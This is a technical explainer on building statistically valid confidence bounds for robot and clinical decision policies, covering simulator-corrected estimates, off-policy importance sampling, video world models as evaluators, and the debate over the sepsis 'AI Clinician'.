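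### How closely the simulator has to agree

If real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their difference has 2(1 − ρ) times that variance. When ρ is below 0.5, this factor exceeds 1, and the correction adds more noise than the simulator removes. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can therefore give worse intervals than the real measurements alone, and offers a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions.

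The usual remedy is to multiply every simulated score by a factor β:

Ĵ = β × (average of f over the simulations) + average of (Y − βf) over the pairs

Any β fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. With β = 0, the evaluator ignores the simulator. The best β reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ² × N/(n + N), compared with using the real trials alone. The table shows how many real trials alone would give the same precision as 60 pairs when simulations are unlimited and the two variances are equal.

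| Correlation within pairs | Without scaling | With the best β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 316 |

A simulator reduces the number of real trials needed only to the extent that it predicts which attempts will succeed. The correlation between real and simulated outcomes must be high to save many trials, and even a perfect simulator may not achieve that. Suppose every attempt has an 80% chance of success whatever the starting position, and the simulator reproduces this chance exactly. Real and simulated runs still succeed or fail independently, so the correlation is zero and the simulator saves no trials.

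### A test on a real robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues used this approach in SureSim, the method they present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also copied the table, cameras and background into a physics simulator. To raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, they ran the policy with the same random seed in both settings and averaged the simulated scores over starting positions within a small square around the real starting position.

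SureSim combines all the results into a single list with one value per setting. That value starts as the simulated score f. If the setting also has a real trial with score Y, SureSim adds the difference Y − f, multiplied by (n + N)/n to make up for the settings without one. With n = 60 pairs and N = 700 extra simulations, the multiplier is 12.7. The average of the list is unbiased, and a betting-based interval around it has an exact coverage guarantee.

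The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. A dropped or badly placed object could earn partial credit. Each of the 60 real scores was an average over five starting positions, for a total of 300 physical attempts. The correlation within pairs was 0.72. With 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real scores alone. Badithela and colleagues calculate that this saved over 25% of the real evaluations.

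The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the savings were just over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation dropped to −0.05, and SureSim no longer did better than real trials alone. The simulator correctly ranked that position as the hardest, but it couldn't predict which attempts from the other three would fail.

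That last result is a concern for deployment. On the three easier positions the policy averaged 0.983, so its real scores hardly varied and a simulator had little to predict. The same will often be true of a policy good enough for high-risk use. Its remaining failures are rare, and a simulator helps this method only if it predicts them correctly.

The savings also depend on the baseline method. For the tomato policy, the 60 real scores had a variance of 0.104, so a normal approximation from those scores alone would give an interval about 0.14 wide. This is narrower than SureSim's 0.16 but lacks the exact guarantee. Newer exact methods produce intervals close to the normal width, so they might narrow the interval as much as the simulator did. An evaluator could also try combining these methods with the simulator.

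### Two ways the interval can still fail

The extra simulations used objects from a public collection of 3D models, because nobody has a large set of real objects with matching models. For π0 with four positions, the real scores averaged 0.825, while the simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.825 − 0.820 + 0.772 = 0.777. If the extra objects are harder, the interval is centred on the policy's performance with a harder mix of objects than in the real trials. That error is safe because it underestimates performance, but easier extra objects would push the estimate up. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes both sets of objects come from the same distribution.

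Badithela and colleagues also tested an earlier method that uses the scaled simulator as a control variate, estimates the remaining variance from the pairs, and applies Chebyshev's inequality. On artificial data with 100 pairs, its intervals lost coverage as the number of simulations grew. This happened in the same settings where its intervals were narrower than SureSim's. They attribute the failures to an over-optimistic choice of the scaling factor when there are few pairs. At a 99% confidence level, the method kept its coverage and its intervals were sometimes narrower than SureSim's, but an evaluator with one real dataset cannot tell which case applies. SureSim kept its coverage in all the settings they tried.

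### Doing without matched pairs

Recreating a real starting position in a simulator can be difficult or impossible. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, replace the matched simulation with a neural network that predicts the outcome from the starting scene. In one test, a robot arm stacked a red cube on a green one, and they couldn't measure the cubes' exact positions without a motion-tracking system. Their procedure was as follows:

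1. Train the network on 5,000 simulated attempts, which may come from a different policy.
2. Fine-tune it on part of the 100 real attempts.
3. Arrange the cubes 200 more times, photograph them without running the robot, and average the network's predictions for these scenes.
4. Add the average difference between the real outcomes and the predictions on the real attempts left out of step 2.

The simulated attempts only train the network, so they don't bias the estimate even if they are unrealistic. The photographs and the real attempts must come from the conditions the robot will meet in deployment. To avoid wasting real attempts, Luo and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 4 so that every attempt is left out in turn. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found this kind of rotation consistently more powerful than setting aside one fixed part of the data for training.

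The largest gain was in a test of a driving policy, where the variance fell by 38.4%, so 200 evaluated drives gave about as precise an estimate as 325 would have without the correction. The "real" outcomes in this test came from a detailed driving simulator. With n evaluated drives and N extra scenes without one, the possible reduction in variance is ρ² × N/(n + N). At the reported correlation ρ of about 0.83, this is 39% with the test's 257 extra scenes and 69% with unlimited ones. Recording more scenes would therefore probably have helped more than improving the network. The intervals rely on the normal approximation, so their coverage is not guaranteed in small samples.

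Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid pairing in another way. They use simulators only to decide how much to bet in a betting-based interval. Each simulator supplies a predicted mean m and variance v for the real score. To test a candidate mean μ, the evaluator bets

λ = (m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

before seeing the next real result. (The full method can shrink this bet and caps it so the money can't run out.) Suppose a simulator predicts a success rate of 0.80, with a variance of 0.16, and the evaluator wants to rule out 0.70. Then λ is 0.59, so a success multiplies the money by 1.18 and a failure multiplies it by 0.59. If the true rate is 0.65, the evaluator tends to lose money and the policy is unlikely to pass. A wrong simulator makes the bets less profitable, but coverage remains valid because only real outcomes change the amount of money. With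 several simulators, the method gradually shifts its trust to those that fit the real results best.

An earlier paper on the same idea, Mahboob, Chen and Weng's *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), used betting to improve estimates of robot performance. The newer version produces intervals that stay valid when an evaluator checks them after every trial. In synthetic and robot tests, the intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, and about 32% narrower with up to 30 trials. These averages cover methods of very different strength, so the gain over the best one may be much smaller. With a deliberately biased set of simulators, the average reduction in width was 23%, with a spread of 60 percentage points.

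This approach has a limit that paired correction doesn't. The evaluator uses only a mean and a variance from each simulator, so even with a perfect simulator, it can at best bet as if it knew the true success rate. In the earlier betting example, betting with that knowledge still took about 120 real attempts on average to show that a rate of 0.80 beats 0.70. Paired correction could need fewer because it can use a simulator's predictions for individual attempts.

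### When nobody may run the new policy

In a hospital, the evaluator may have no real trials of the target policy at all, only a log from another one. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, adapt the correction to this case. Their estimator, DR-PPI, combines prediction-powered inference with ideas from doubly robust estimation:

1. Split the log in half and fit a generative model of the environment to the first half.
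2. Simulate many trajectories of the target policy in this model and average their returns.
3. For each real trajectory in the second half, multiply its return by its importance weight. Subtract the average return of simulated target-policy trajectories that begin in the same state.
4. Average these differences and add them to the result of step 2.
5. Swap the two halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

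With ordinary importance sampling and exact action probabilities, the weighted real returns average J, so the model's error cancels as before. The weights still add noise, however. In step 3, the evaluator subtracts a number that depends only on the starting state, which can cancel differences between starting states but not the noise from actions later in the trajectory. If all trajectories start in the same state, DR-PPI with unlimited simulations gives exactly the same estimate as ordinary importance sampling. Jiang and Li's estimator can remove more noise because it applies the model at every step and multiplies its predictions by the same probability ratios as the rewards.

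Mandyam and colleagues tested DR-PPI on four problems: managing a shop's inventory, treating simulated sepsis patients, making a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, and giving potassium to real hospital patients. They also tested the simpler method of pooling real and synthetic trajectories in one importance-sampling estimate. The table gives the 95% intervals.

| Problem | True value | Pooled data | Importance sampling, real data only | DR-PPI |
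|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.5 | −808 to −754 | −2,139 to −210 | −2,106 to −188 |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | −0.002 to 0.006 | −1.68 to −0.10 | −1.45 to −0.26 |
| Cheetah | 1,976 | 970 to 1,122 | 1,814 to 2,096 | 1,821 to 2,103 |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 0.711 to 0.719 | 0.31 to 1.50 | 0.29 to 1.48 |

Pooling gave narrow intervals that missed the true value on all four problems. For sepsis and potassium they were 0.008 wide, while the valid intervals from DR-PPI were 1.19 wide. An evaluator can easily generate enough synthetic trajectories to make the interval very narrow, but generating more doesn't remove the bias they introduce. In the sepsis problem the whole pooled interval lies far above the true value, so a hospital with a baseline of −0.30 would approve a policy whose true value is −0.56.

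DR-PPI's intervals contained the truth in all four rows, but most of them are too wide to support a decision. If the current sepsis treatment were worth −0.70, the new policy would be an improvement, but its interval could not show this because the lower end is −1.45. Excluding −0.70 would take about 18 times as much data, even if the interval were centred on the true value. The cheetah interval is narrow enough to approve the policy against a baseline of 1,800, but so is the interval from ordinary importance sampling. The synthetic data helped noticeably only for sepsis, where the interval was 25% narrower than with importance sampling. A standard doubly robust estimate without synthetic data came close to that, with a width of 1.23.

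### How far to trust DR-PPI's coverage

Over repeated datasets, DR-PPI's 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time for inventory, sepsis and the cheetah, and 98% of the time for potassium. These figures come from only 50 repetitions per problem, or 25 for the cheetah. A result of 48 out of 50 is consistent with true coverage from about 86% to 99.5%, and for 24 out of 25 the lower end of that range is about 80%.

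The potassium result warrants extra caution. The log came from patients who received lower doses, while Mandyam and colleagues took the "true" value of the higher-dose policy from other patients, who received higher doses. Doctors presumably had reasons for giving those patients more potassium, so the two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome. The researchers also had to estimate both policies' action probabilities from the records.

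Assuming the wrong action probabilities for the behaviour policy can reduce coverage considerably. In the inventory problem, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with equal probability (about 0.091). The researchers raised the assumed probability of five actions and lowered that of five others by the same amount.

| Error in the assumed probabilities | DR-PPI's coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
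| 0.005 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 82% |
| 0.03 | 72% |

An error of 0.01 is about 11% of the true probability. Errors of this size in the same direction at all 20 steps would change a trajectory's weight by a factor of about 8. An evaluator who has to guess what doctors would have done could easily make them.

The theory guarantees correct coverage only as the amount of data grows, and it doesn't account for the cap that Mandyam and colleagues sometimes place on the importance weights. They use this cap, which grows with √n, when a few weights are so large that the interval would be useless. Like other forms of clipping, it lowers the estimate if returns are positive, which is safe for a lower bound, but raises it if they are negative. Returns are negative on average in the inventory and sepsis problems, so capping there would bias the estimate upward and could make the lower bound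 too high.

They also suggest using the narrower of the DR-PPI interval and a bootstrapped importance-sampling interval, but choosing after seeing both could raise the error rate from 5% to as much as 10%.

### Video models as simulators

Building a realistic physics simulator can take months, so robotics researchers increasingly use *video world models*, which generate the camera images that would follow a robot's actions. The policy reacts to these images as it would to real ones, and a person or another AI model judges whether it succeeded.

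Many published results look excellent. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies on the same 90 real sessions and reports a correlation of 0.983 between real and predicted success rates. In *PrimeSim* (2026), the model ranks eight policies correctly and is off by 2.8 percentage points on average, but it is compared with a conventional simulator, not a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines an evaluator's quality mainly by how well its scores correlate with real success rates.

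A high correlation across policies helps in choosing which policy to develop further, but it is weak evidence that a policy clears a fixed baseline. A model that overestimates every policy by 10 points has a correlation of 1. The reference model in *PrimeSim* had a correlation of 0.91, yet it underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

The errors don't reliably go in one direction either. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares predictions with more than 1,600 real trials and finds that the model ranks eight policies well but underestimates their success rates. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested make the tasks easier than they really are. One cause is that a model can show the robot holding an object it failed to grasp. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that these hallucinations can inflate success rates,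 and *DreamTrue* (2026) measures the effect. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the fitted line for its baseline models predicts about 18%. Extra training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again compared with a physics simulator.

A learned model can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) finds that some models reverse the real order of two policies when they generate video with only two sampling steps, a setting that saves computing time. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), cautions that a model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the model. The real success rates in these comparisons can also be imprecise because they come from few trials. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses 20 real attempts per policy,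 which can leave a standard error of 11 percentage points, and *Persistent Robot World Models* uses five per task and policy.

An evaluator could correct a video model with real trials, like any other simulator, and get an unbiased estimate. The number of real trials this saves depends on the correlation between real and generated attempts of a single policy, which can be far lower than the correlation across policies. If a model gave each policy exactly the right success rate, but its outcomes on individual attempts were unrelated to the real ones, it would have a perfect correlation across policies and save no real trials. Badithela and colleagues see video models as an appealing alternative to physics simulators and call for measuring the correlation between paired attempts.

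The 90 matched sessions in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* are the right kind of data for such a measurement. However, that paper's model is given the policy's actions, apparently taken from the real session. To simulate attempts that nobody has run, it would have to supply images the policy can respond to, as the DeepMind system does.

Video models can also help find dangerous behaviour before a real trial. The DeepMind team edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, then let a policy act in the generated video. In the video, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team then rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

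## Checking the evaluation and making the decision

An evaluator who has computed a lower bound still has to find out whether it is reliable. It is best to check the average importance weight first, then the effective sample size, the influence of the largest weights, the agreement between different estimators, and finally the bound's coverage in a simulator. This order matters because an early failure makes the later results hard to interpret.

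### Checking the weights

Importance weights have an expected value of 1 whatever the returns are, so the evaluator can check them before looking at any outcomes. In the factory's one-step example, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With 1,000 logged attempts, the average weight has a standard error of 0.025 and should lie between about 0.95 and 1.05.

An average weight well above 1 usually means that the evaluator has the wrong action probabilities. If the old controller used a fast grip on 80% of attempts, the evaluator assumes 50%, and the new policy always uses the fast grip, the average is 1.6. An average well below 1 can mean that the log lacks some of the new policy's actions. For example, a policy that picks up 30% of parts by suction gets an average of 0.7 from a log with no suction. A low average can also mean that the horizon is too long for the log.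 In the 20-step example with 1,000 trajectories, the average is typically about a third because the heaviest trajectories haven't occurred yet.

The evaluator can tell these causes apart by averaging the running weight after each step. Wrong probabilities usually move the average away from 1 in the first few steps, while it is still precise. If the average stays close to 1 at first and then falls, the horizon is more likely the cause. Weighted importance sampling hides these deviations because it divides by the sum of the weights, so the evaluator has to check the average before using it.

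An average weight close to 1 doesn't rule out hidden factors. In the earlier example, where operators could see grease that the log didn't record, the weights average exactly 1, but the estimate averages 0.86 for a policy with J = 0.70.

The effective sample size needed depends on the decision. With an effective sample size of m, the standard error is roughly σ/√m. If σ = 0.4 and the policy is really 0.08 better than the baseline, the evaluator needs an effective sample size of 68 for the policy to have even a 50% chance of passing. The computed effective sample size can also be too high, as it was in the 20-step example.

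The evaluator next checks how much of the estimate comes from a few trajectories. Suppose 500 logged trajectories give an estimate of 0.74, and the largest weighted return is 60. That one trajectory contributes 60/500 = 0.12, and without it the estimate falls to 0.62, below the 0.70 baseline. The evaluator shouldn't report 0.62 instead, because dropping large values biases the estimate downward, but a decision that depends on one trajectory needs more data. Reading the trajectories with the largest weights individually also helps, because they may contain recording errors or be unusually short.

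These checks are necessary even if the evaluator designed the data collection to reduce variance. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) concentrates robot tests on situations that a learned model rates as risky, then reweights the results. It warns that evaluators must judge the gain in precision from the actual weights and outcomes rather than assume it from the design.

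### Comparing estimators

Importance sampling relies on correct action probabilities, while fitted Q-evaluation relies on an accurate regression and a state that contains everything relevant. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one is wrong. Because both come from the same log, their errors are correlated, so the evaluator can't combine the two standard errors as if they were independent. The evaluator can instead resample whole trajectories, compute both estimates on each resampled log, and measure the spread of their difference.

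Two other policies are useful for testing the evaluation method, the behaviour policy and one that is obviously bad. The average recorded return is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's J, so fitted Q-evaluation should reproduce it. In the sedative study by Lee and colleagues, the two estimates for the clinicians differed by 0.33, which was a warning about the method regardless of its estimate for the learned policy. If an obviously bad policy, such as one that never closes the gripper, scores well, something is wrong with the evaluation.

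Disagreement between estimators is more informative than agreement, because they can share an error. In the grease example, fitted Q-evaluation also gives 0.86 because it learns from the same mostly clean parts.

### Testing coverage where the truth is known

A simulator lets the evaluator test the whole procedure:

1. Build a simulated task with the same number of steps as the real one and similar policies.
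2. Run the target policy in it many times, perhaps a million, to find its true J.
3. Generate a log as large as the real one with the behaviour policy, and compute the interval.
4. Repeat step 3 at least 100 times and count how many intervals contain J.

The measured coverage is itself an estimate. If the true coverage is 95%, its standard error with 100 repetitions is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or about 2 percentage points. A correct procedure would miss the true value 10 or more times out of 100 in only about 3% of such tests, so a measured coverage of 90% is a reason to worry. With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

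A test in a simulator fitted to the log can be too easy, because the simulator usually satisfies the estimator's assumptions. The evaluator should therefore also break some of those assumptions on purpose. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient's diabetes status has a 25% chance of being omitted from the log, and the test repeats the evaluation on 50 logs of 10,000 trajectories. The review *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by Oberst and Sontag in a similar simulator. They evaluated a learned policy by weighted importance sampling and with a learned model, and comparison with the simulator's true outcomes showed that such evaluations can be too optimistic.

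### A worked decision

Suppose the factory's baseline is 0.70. Importance sampling on the old controller's log gives a 95% lower bound of 0.62 for the new policy, while fitted Q-evaluation on the same log gives a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.82. The policy fails the deployment rule under importance sampling but passes under fitted Q-evaluation.

The bound of 0.62 isn't evidence that the policy is bad. It might come from an estimate of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.085, which would be consistent with a policy either much better or slightly worse than the old controller.

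The interval's width reflects only the random variation in the estimate, not its bias, so a narrow interval is not enough to show that the new policy is better. The estimate is 0.80, so an upward bias of 0.10 would mean that the new policy is no better than the old one. In a 20-step task, an overestimate of 0.005 in each regression is enough to produce that bias.

Importance sampling is too noisy here to reveal such a bias. The two estimates differ by 0.04. If their errors are roughly independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.086, so the bias could be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.21. The estimates are consistent with each other, but a bias of 0.10 is well within that range.

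The factory should therefore run a supervised pilot. If the true value is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.4 / (0.78 − 0.70))² ≈ 155

The planned value of 0.78 is the lower end of the interval from fitted Q-evaluation. Using a biased estimate for planning is safe because an error in it changes the policy's chance of passing but not whether the bound is valid. With 155 runs, the standard error is 0.032, and the policy passes if its average return is above 0.753.

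| True value of the new policy | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.2% |
| 0.70 | 5% |
| 0.74 | 34% |
| 0.78 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 93% |

A policy with a value of 0.74 would be a real improvement, but it would fail this pilot about two times in three. The pilot would need about 620 runs to give it an 80% chance of passing. The factory has to decide beforehand whether an improvement of 0.04 is worth that much testing.

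The factory can also use the learned values as a control variate to reduce the number of runs the pilot needs. About 116 runs are enough if the values predict individual outcomes from the starting position with a correlation of 0.5 and the factory has many recorded starting positions. The conditions for correcting a simulator also apply here.

### Choosing among several candidates

If the factory tests ten candidates at δ = 0.05 each, the chance of approving a bad one can be much higher than 5%. The simplest remedy is to compute each bound at δ/10 = 0.005. The chance that at least one of the ten bounds is too high is then at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, even if the tests share data, so the factory can pick any candidate that passes.

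This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.576, so a candidate with a true value of 0.78 now needs about 292 runs for an 80% chance of passing, or 2,920 runs for all ten candidates. Choosing one candidate from the log and testing it alone usually takes fewer runs, in this case 155 fresh ones, but risks choosing the wrong candidate.

Kuzborskij and colleagues recommend choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound, because choosing the one with the highest estimate can lead to large losses. Under their rule, a candidate with an estimate of 0.90 and a lower bound of 0.40 ranks below one with an estimate of 0.80 and a lower bound of 0.72. The rule favours candidates that the log covers well.

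Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, show that importance sampling can pick the worse of two policies more often than not, even though its estimates are unbiased. Their simplest example has two actions, adapted here with factory numbers. The old controller uses a standard grip on 99% of attempts, for a return of 0.7, and a new grip on 1%, for a return of 1, so its J is 0.703. The new policy always uses the new grip, so its J is 1. The log contains 50 attempts by the old controller, and every attempt with the new grip gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100.

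| Times the new grip appears in the log | Probability | Estimate for the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 2 |
| 2 or more | 8.9% | 4 or more |

The estimate for the new policy averages 1, so it is unbiased. But in 60.5% of datasets it is 0, and the evaluator picks the old controller. This can happen because the evaluator picks the policy with the higher estimate in a single dataset, while unbiasedness only describes the average over many. When most of that average comes from rare, very large estimates, the typical estimate is too low. In this example, the evaluator needs 69 attempts to pick the better policy more than half the time.

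The problem can also arise between two new policies that differ equally from the old one. Doroudi and colleagues describe a chain of ten states in which going left earns 1 and returns to the start, while going right earns nothing until the far end, where it earns 10 per step. The behaviour policy chooses directions at random for 200 steps. About 60% of the time, importance sampling with 1,000 trajectories gives the higher estimate to the policy that nearly always goes left, although the other policy is far better. Weighted importance sampling ranks the two wrongly about 95% of the time.

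Policies that do well in short trajectories have a similar advantage, because the weight of a long trajectory is a product of more ratios and is typically tiny. This matters if, for example, students stop using a teaching program when it is bad. Doroudi and colleagues suggest estimating the return separately for each trajectory length and then combining the results. This helped in their tests but has no guarantee.

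They also prove a condition under which importance sampling picks the better policy at least half the time:

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ |J₁ − J₂| × √(2n / ln 2)

where w is each policy's largest possible weight and V its largest possible return. For one-step decisions with weights up to 1.8, returns up to 1 and a true difference of 0.05, about 1,800 attempts satisfy it. For the 20-step task, it takes about 9 trillion trajectories. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller log may do.

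A valid bound on fresh data still protects the factory from deploying a policy worse than the baseline, but the factory may already have discarded the best candidate.

### The sepsis "AI Clinician"

The best-known medical example of these problems is the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Every four hours it recommends a dose of intravenous fluids and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They computed its bound as follows:

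1. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the two doses into 25 combined actions. Survival earned 100 and death −100.
2. They learned a policy from a random 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions.
3. They "softened" the policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time.
4. They estimated its value on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling, and bootstrapped the estimate to get a 95% lower bound.
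5. They repeated this for 500 models and kept the one with the highest lower bound.
6. They tested that model on a second database with 79,073 admissions.

On the second database, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Keeping the best of 500 bounds makes that bound too optimistic, but the test on separate data is the right remedy.

A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of at most about 8%, while the actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. Halving deaths from sepsis just by changing two doses would be extraordinary, so the estimate needs close scrutiny. The result was also sensitive to how the doctors' action probabilities were estimated. When Komorowski and colleagues kept one learned policy but estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the learned policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

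Softening the policy helps less than it seems to. If the 1% is divided equally among the other 24 actions, and the doctors were as likely to choose the system's preferred action as the one they took, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the system even once therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

#### The objections

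*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined this kind of evaluation on similar data a few months before the AI Clinician study came out. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on that study also worked on it, so it was a warning about the method rather than an attack on the system. The researchers also used 750 states and learned a policy from 80% of the patients. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight. With so few patients and a mortality of 21%, the standard error of the estimated mortality would be about 8 percentage points even if their weights were equal.

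Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common action did only a little better, with 167 patients.

The estimators failed several of the checks above. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The learned model predicted a value of about 70, although even zero mortality would give only about 50 at the discount factor used. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. That estimate used only data from patients who had received neither treatment, so it mostly measured how well mild cases do.

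With complete records and enough patients, the weights would correct for this, since the few severe cases left untreated would count heavily. But Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and survival, so clinicians have to judge that. The recommended treatments also depend on how the records are grouped into states. With 100 states, only 26% of the recommendations stayed the same when the grouping was repeated from a different random start.

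In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, too, a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance sampling lets the system avoid hard cases, because when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but barely counts against a policy that would have acted differently. They also built their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of low blood pressure.

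#### The replies

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients, and that one selected patient proves nothing. Both points are fair. They agreed that the no-drug policy scores well because weighting leaves only the healthiest patients. But they argued that the AI Clinician couldn't benefit from the same effect because it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. This argument rules out the extreme case, but the matched patients could still be healthier than average in ways the 750 states don't capture.

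They also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. But a whole sequence of recommended actions can be rare even when each action is common. Even if doctors agreed with the system half the time at every decision, they would agree on 13 decisions in a row for only about one patient in 8,000. In another check, their learned model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, compared with the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model fits the doctors' treatment, but not that it can predict outcomes under a different policy.

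They cited earlier research to argue that consistency matters more than unbiasedness and that bootstrapped intervals are safe enough for healthcare. But consistency helps little when the effective sample size is in the tens, and the bootstrap can't make up for patients who are missing from the data. They did not claim the system was ready for patients, however, and called for prospective tests. Komorowski and two of his co-authors also worked with Gottesman on *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019).

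### A clinical policy study from 2025

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) shows how practice has changed. Its policy decides only whether to start vasopressin as a second vasopressor in a given hour. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere.

They still used weighted importance sampling with bootstrapped intervals. Across the test data, the policy's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The main text doesn't report the effective sample size, which would have been useful because the policy differs so much from what doctors did. The policy would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in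 31%. When both started it, they chose the same hour only 14% of the time.

Kalimouttou and colleagues examined hidden factors much more thoroughly than the 2018 researchers did. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the policy. They calculated an "E-value" of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both matching the policy and dying by a risk ratio of 1.46. Their records omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control, and either might plausibly have an effect that large.

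They also tested for an association that shouldn't exist, between following the policy and whether a death fell in an odd or even hour. The odds ratio was 1.17 (95% interval 0.94 to 1.44), which is not significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out a spurious effect as large as the reported benefit. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

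Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that bedside use requires randomised trials. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that their study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. The evidence justifies a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not deploying the policy.

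### What a bound on the mean leaves out

Even a valid lower bound on J doesn't show how much a policy's results vary. A policy that earns 0.78 on every attempt has the same J as one that earns 1 on 78% of attempts and 0 on the rest. A hospital may well prefer a dosing policy with steady results to one with a slightly better average and occasional disasters.

Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, estimate and bound the variance of a new policy's returns from a log. The variance of the weighted returns is the wrong quantity, because it includes the noise from the weights. In the factory's one-step example, it is 0.71, while the new policy's returns have a variance of only 0.18. The correct formula is

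variance of returns = E[w × G²] − (E[w × G])²

The first term is easy to estimate without bias. The second is harder, because squaring a noisy estimate of J overestimates J² on average. Chandak and colleagues therefore split the log in half, estimate J from each half, and multiply the two estimates. Since the halves are independent, the product equals J² on average.

To bound the variance from above, the evaluator subtracts a lower bound on J² from an upper bound on E[w × G²]. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1, E[w × G²] is at most 0.70, and J is at least 0.74, then the variance is at most about 0.70 − 0.74² = 0.15, and the standard deviation is at most about 0.39. The evaluator has to divide the error probability δ between the two bounds.

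Cutting off large weighted returns is safe only for a lower bound, so the upper bound needs one more step. Chandak and colleagues first subtract the highest possible value of G² from every G², which makes all the weighted values zero or negative. Cutting off the lower tail can then only raise the average, which is safe for an upper bound. Afterwards they add the subtracted value back, which is correct because the weights average 1.

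The method was tested on simulated insulin treatment, online recommendations and a gridworld, with 100 trials each. The exact bounds were reliable but wide. Bootstrapped bounds were tighter, but their error rate can exceed the allowed level, δ. The method also needs known action probabilities, and its variance grows exponentially with trajectory length.

Unusually good results also increase variance, so a limit on variance isn't the same as a limit on disasters. To limit the risk of a specific event, such as a jam or a death, the evaluator can score each trajectory 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, then compute an upper bound on the average score. If no such event happened in supervised runs, the rule of three gives this bound.

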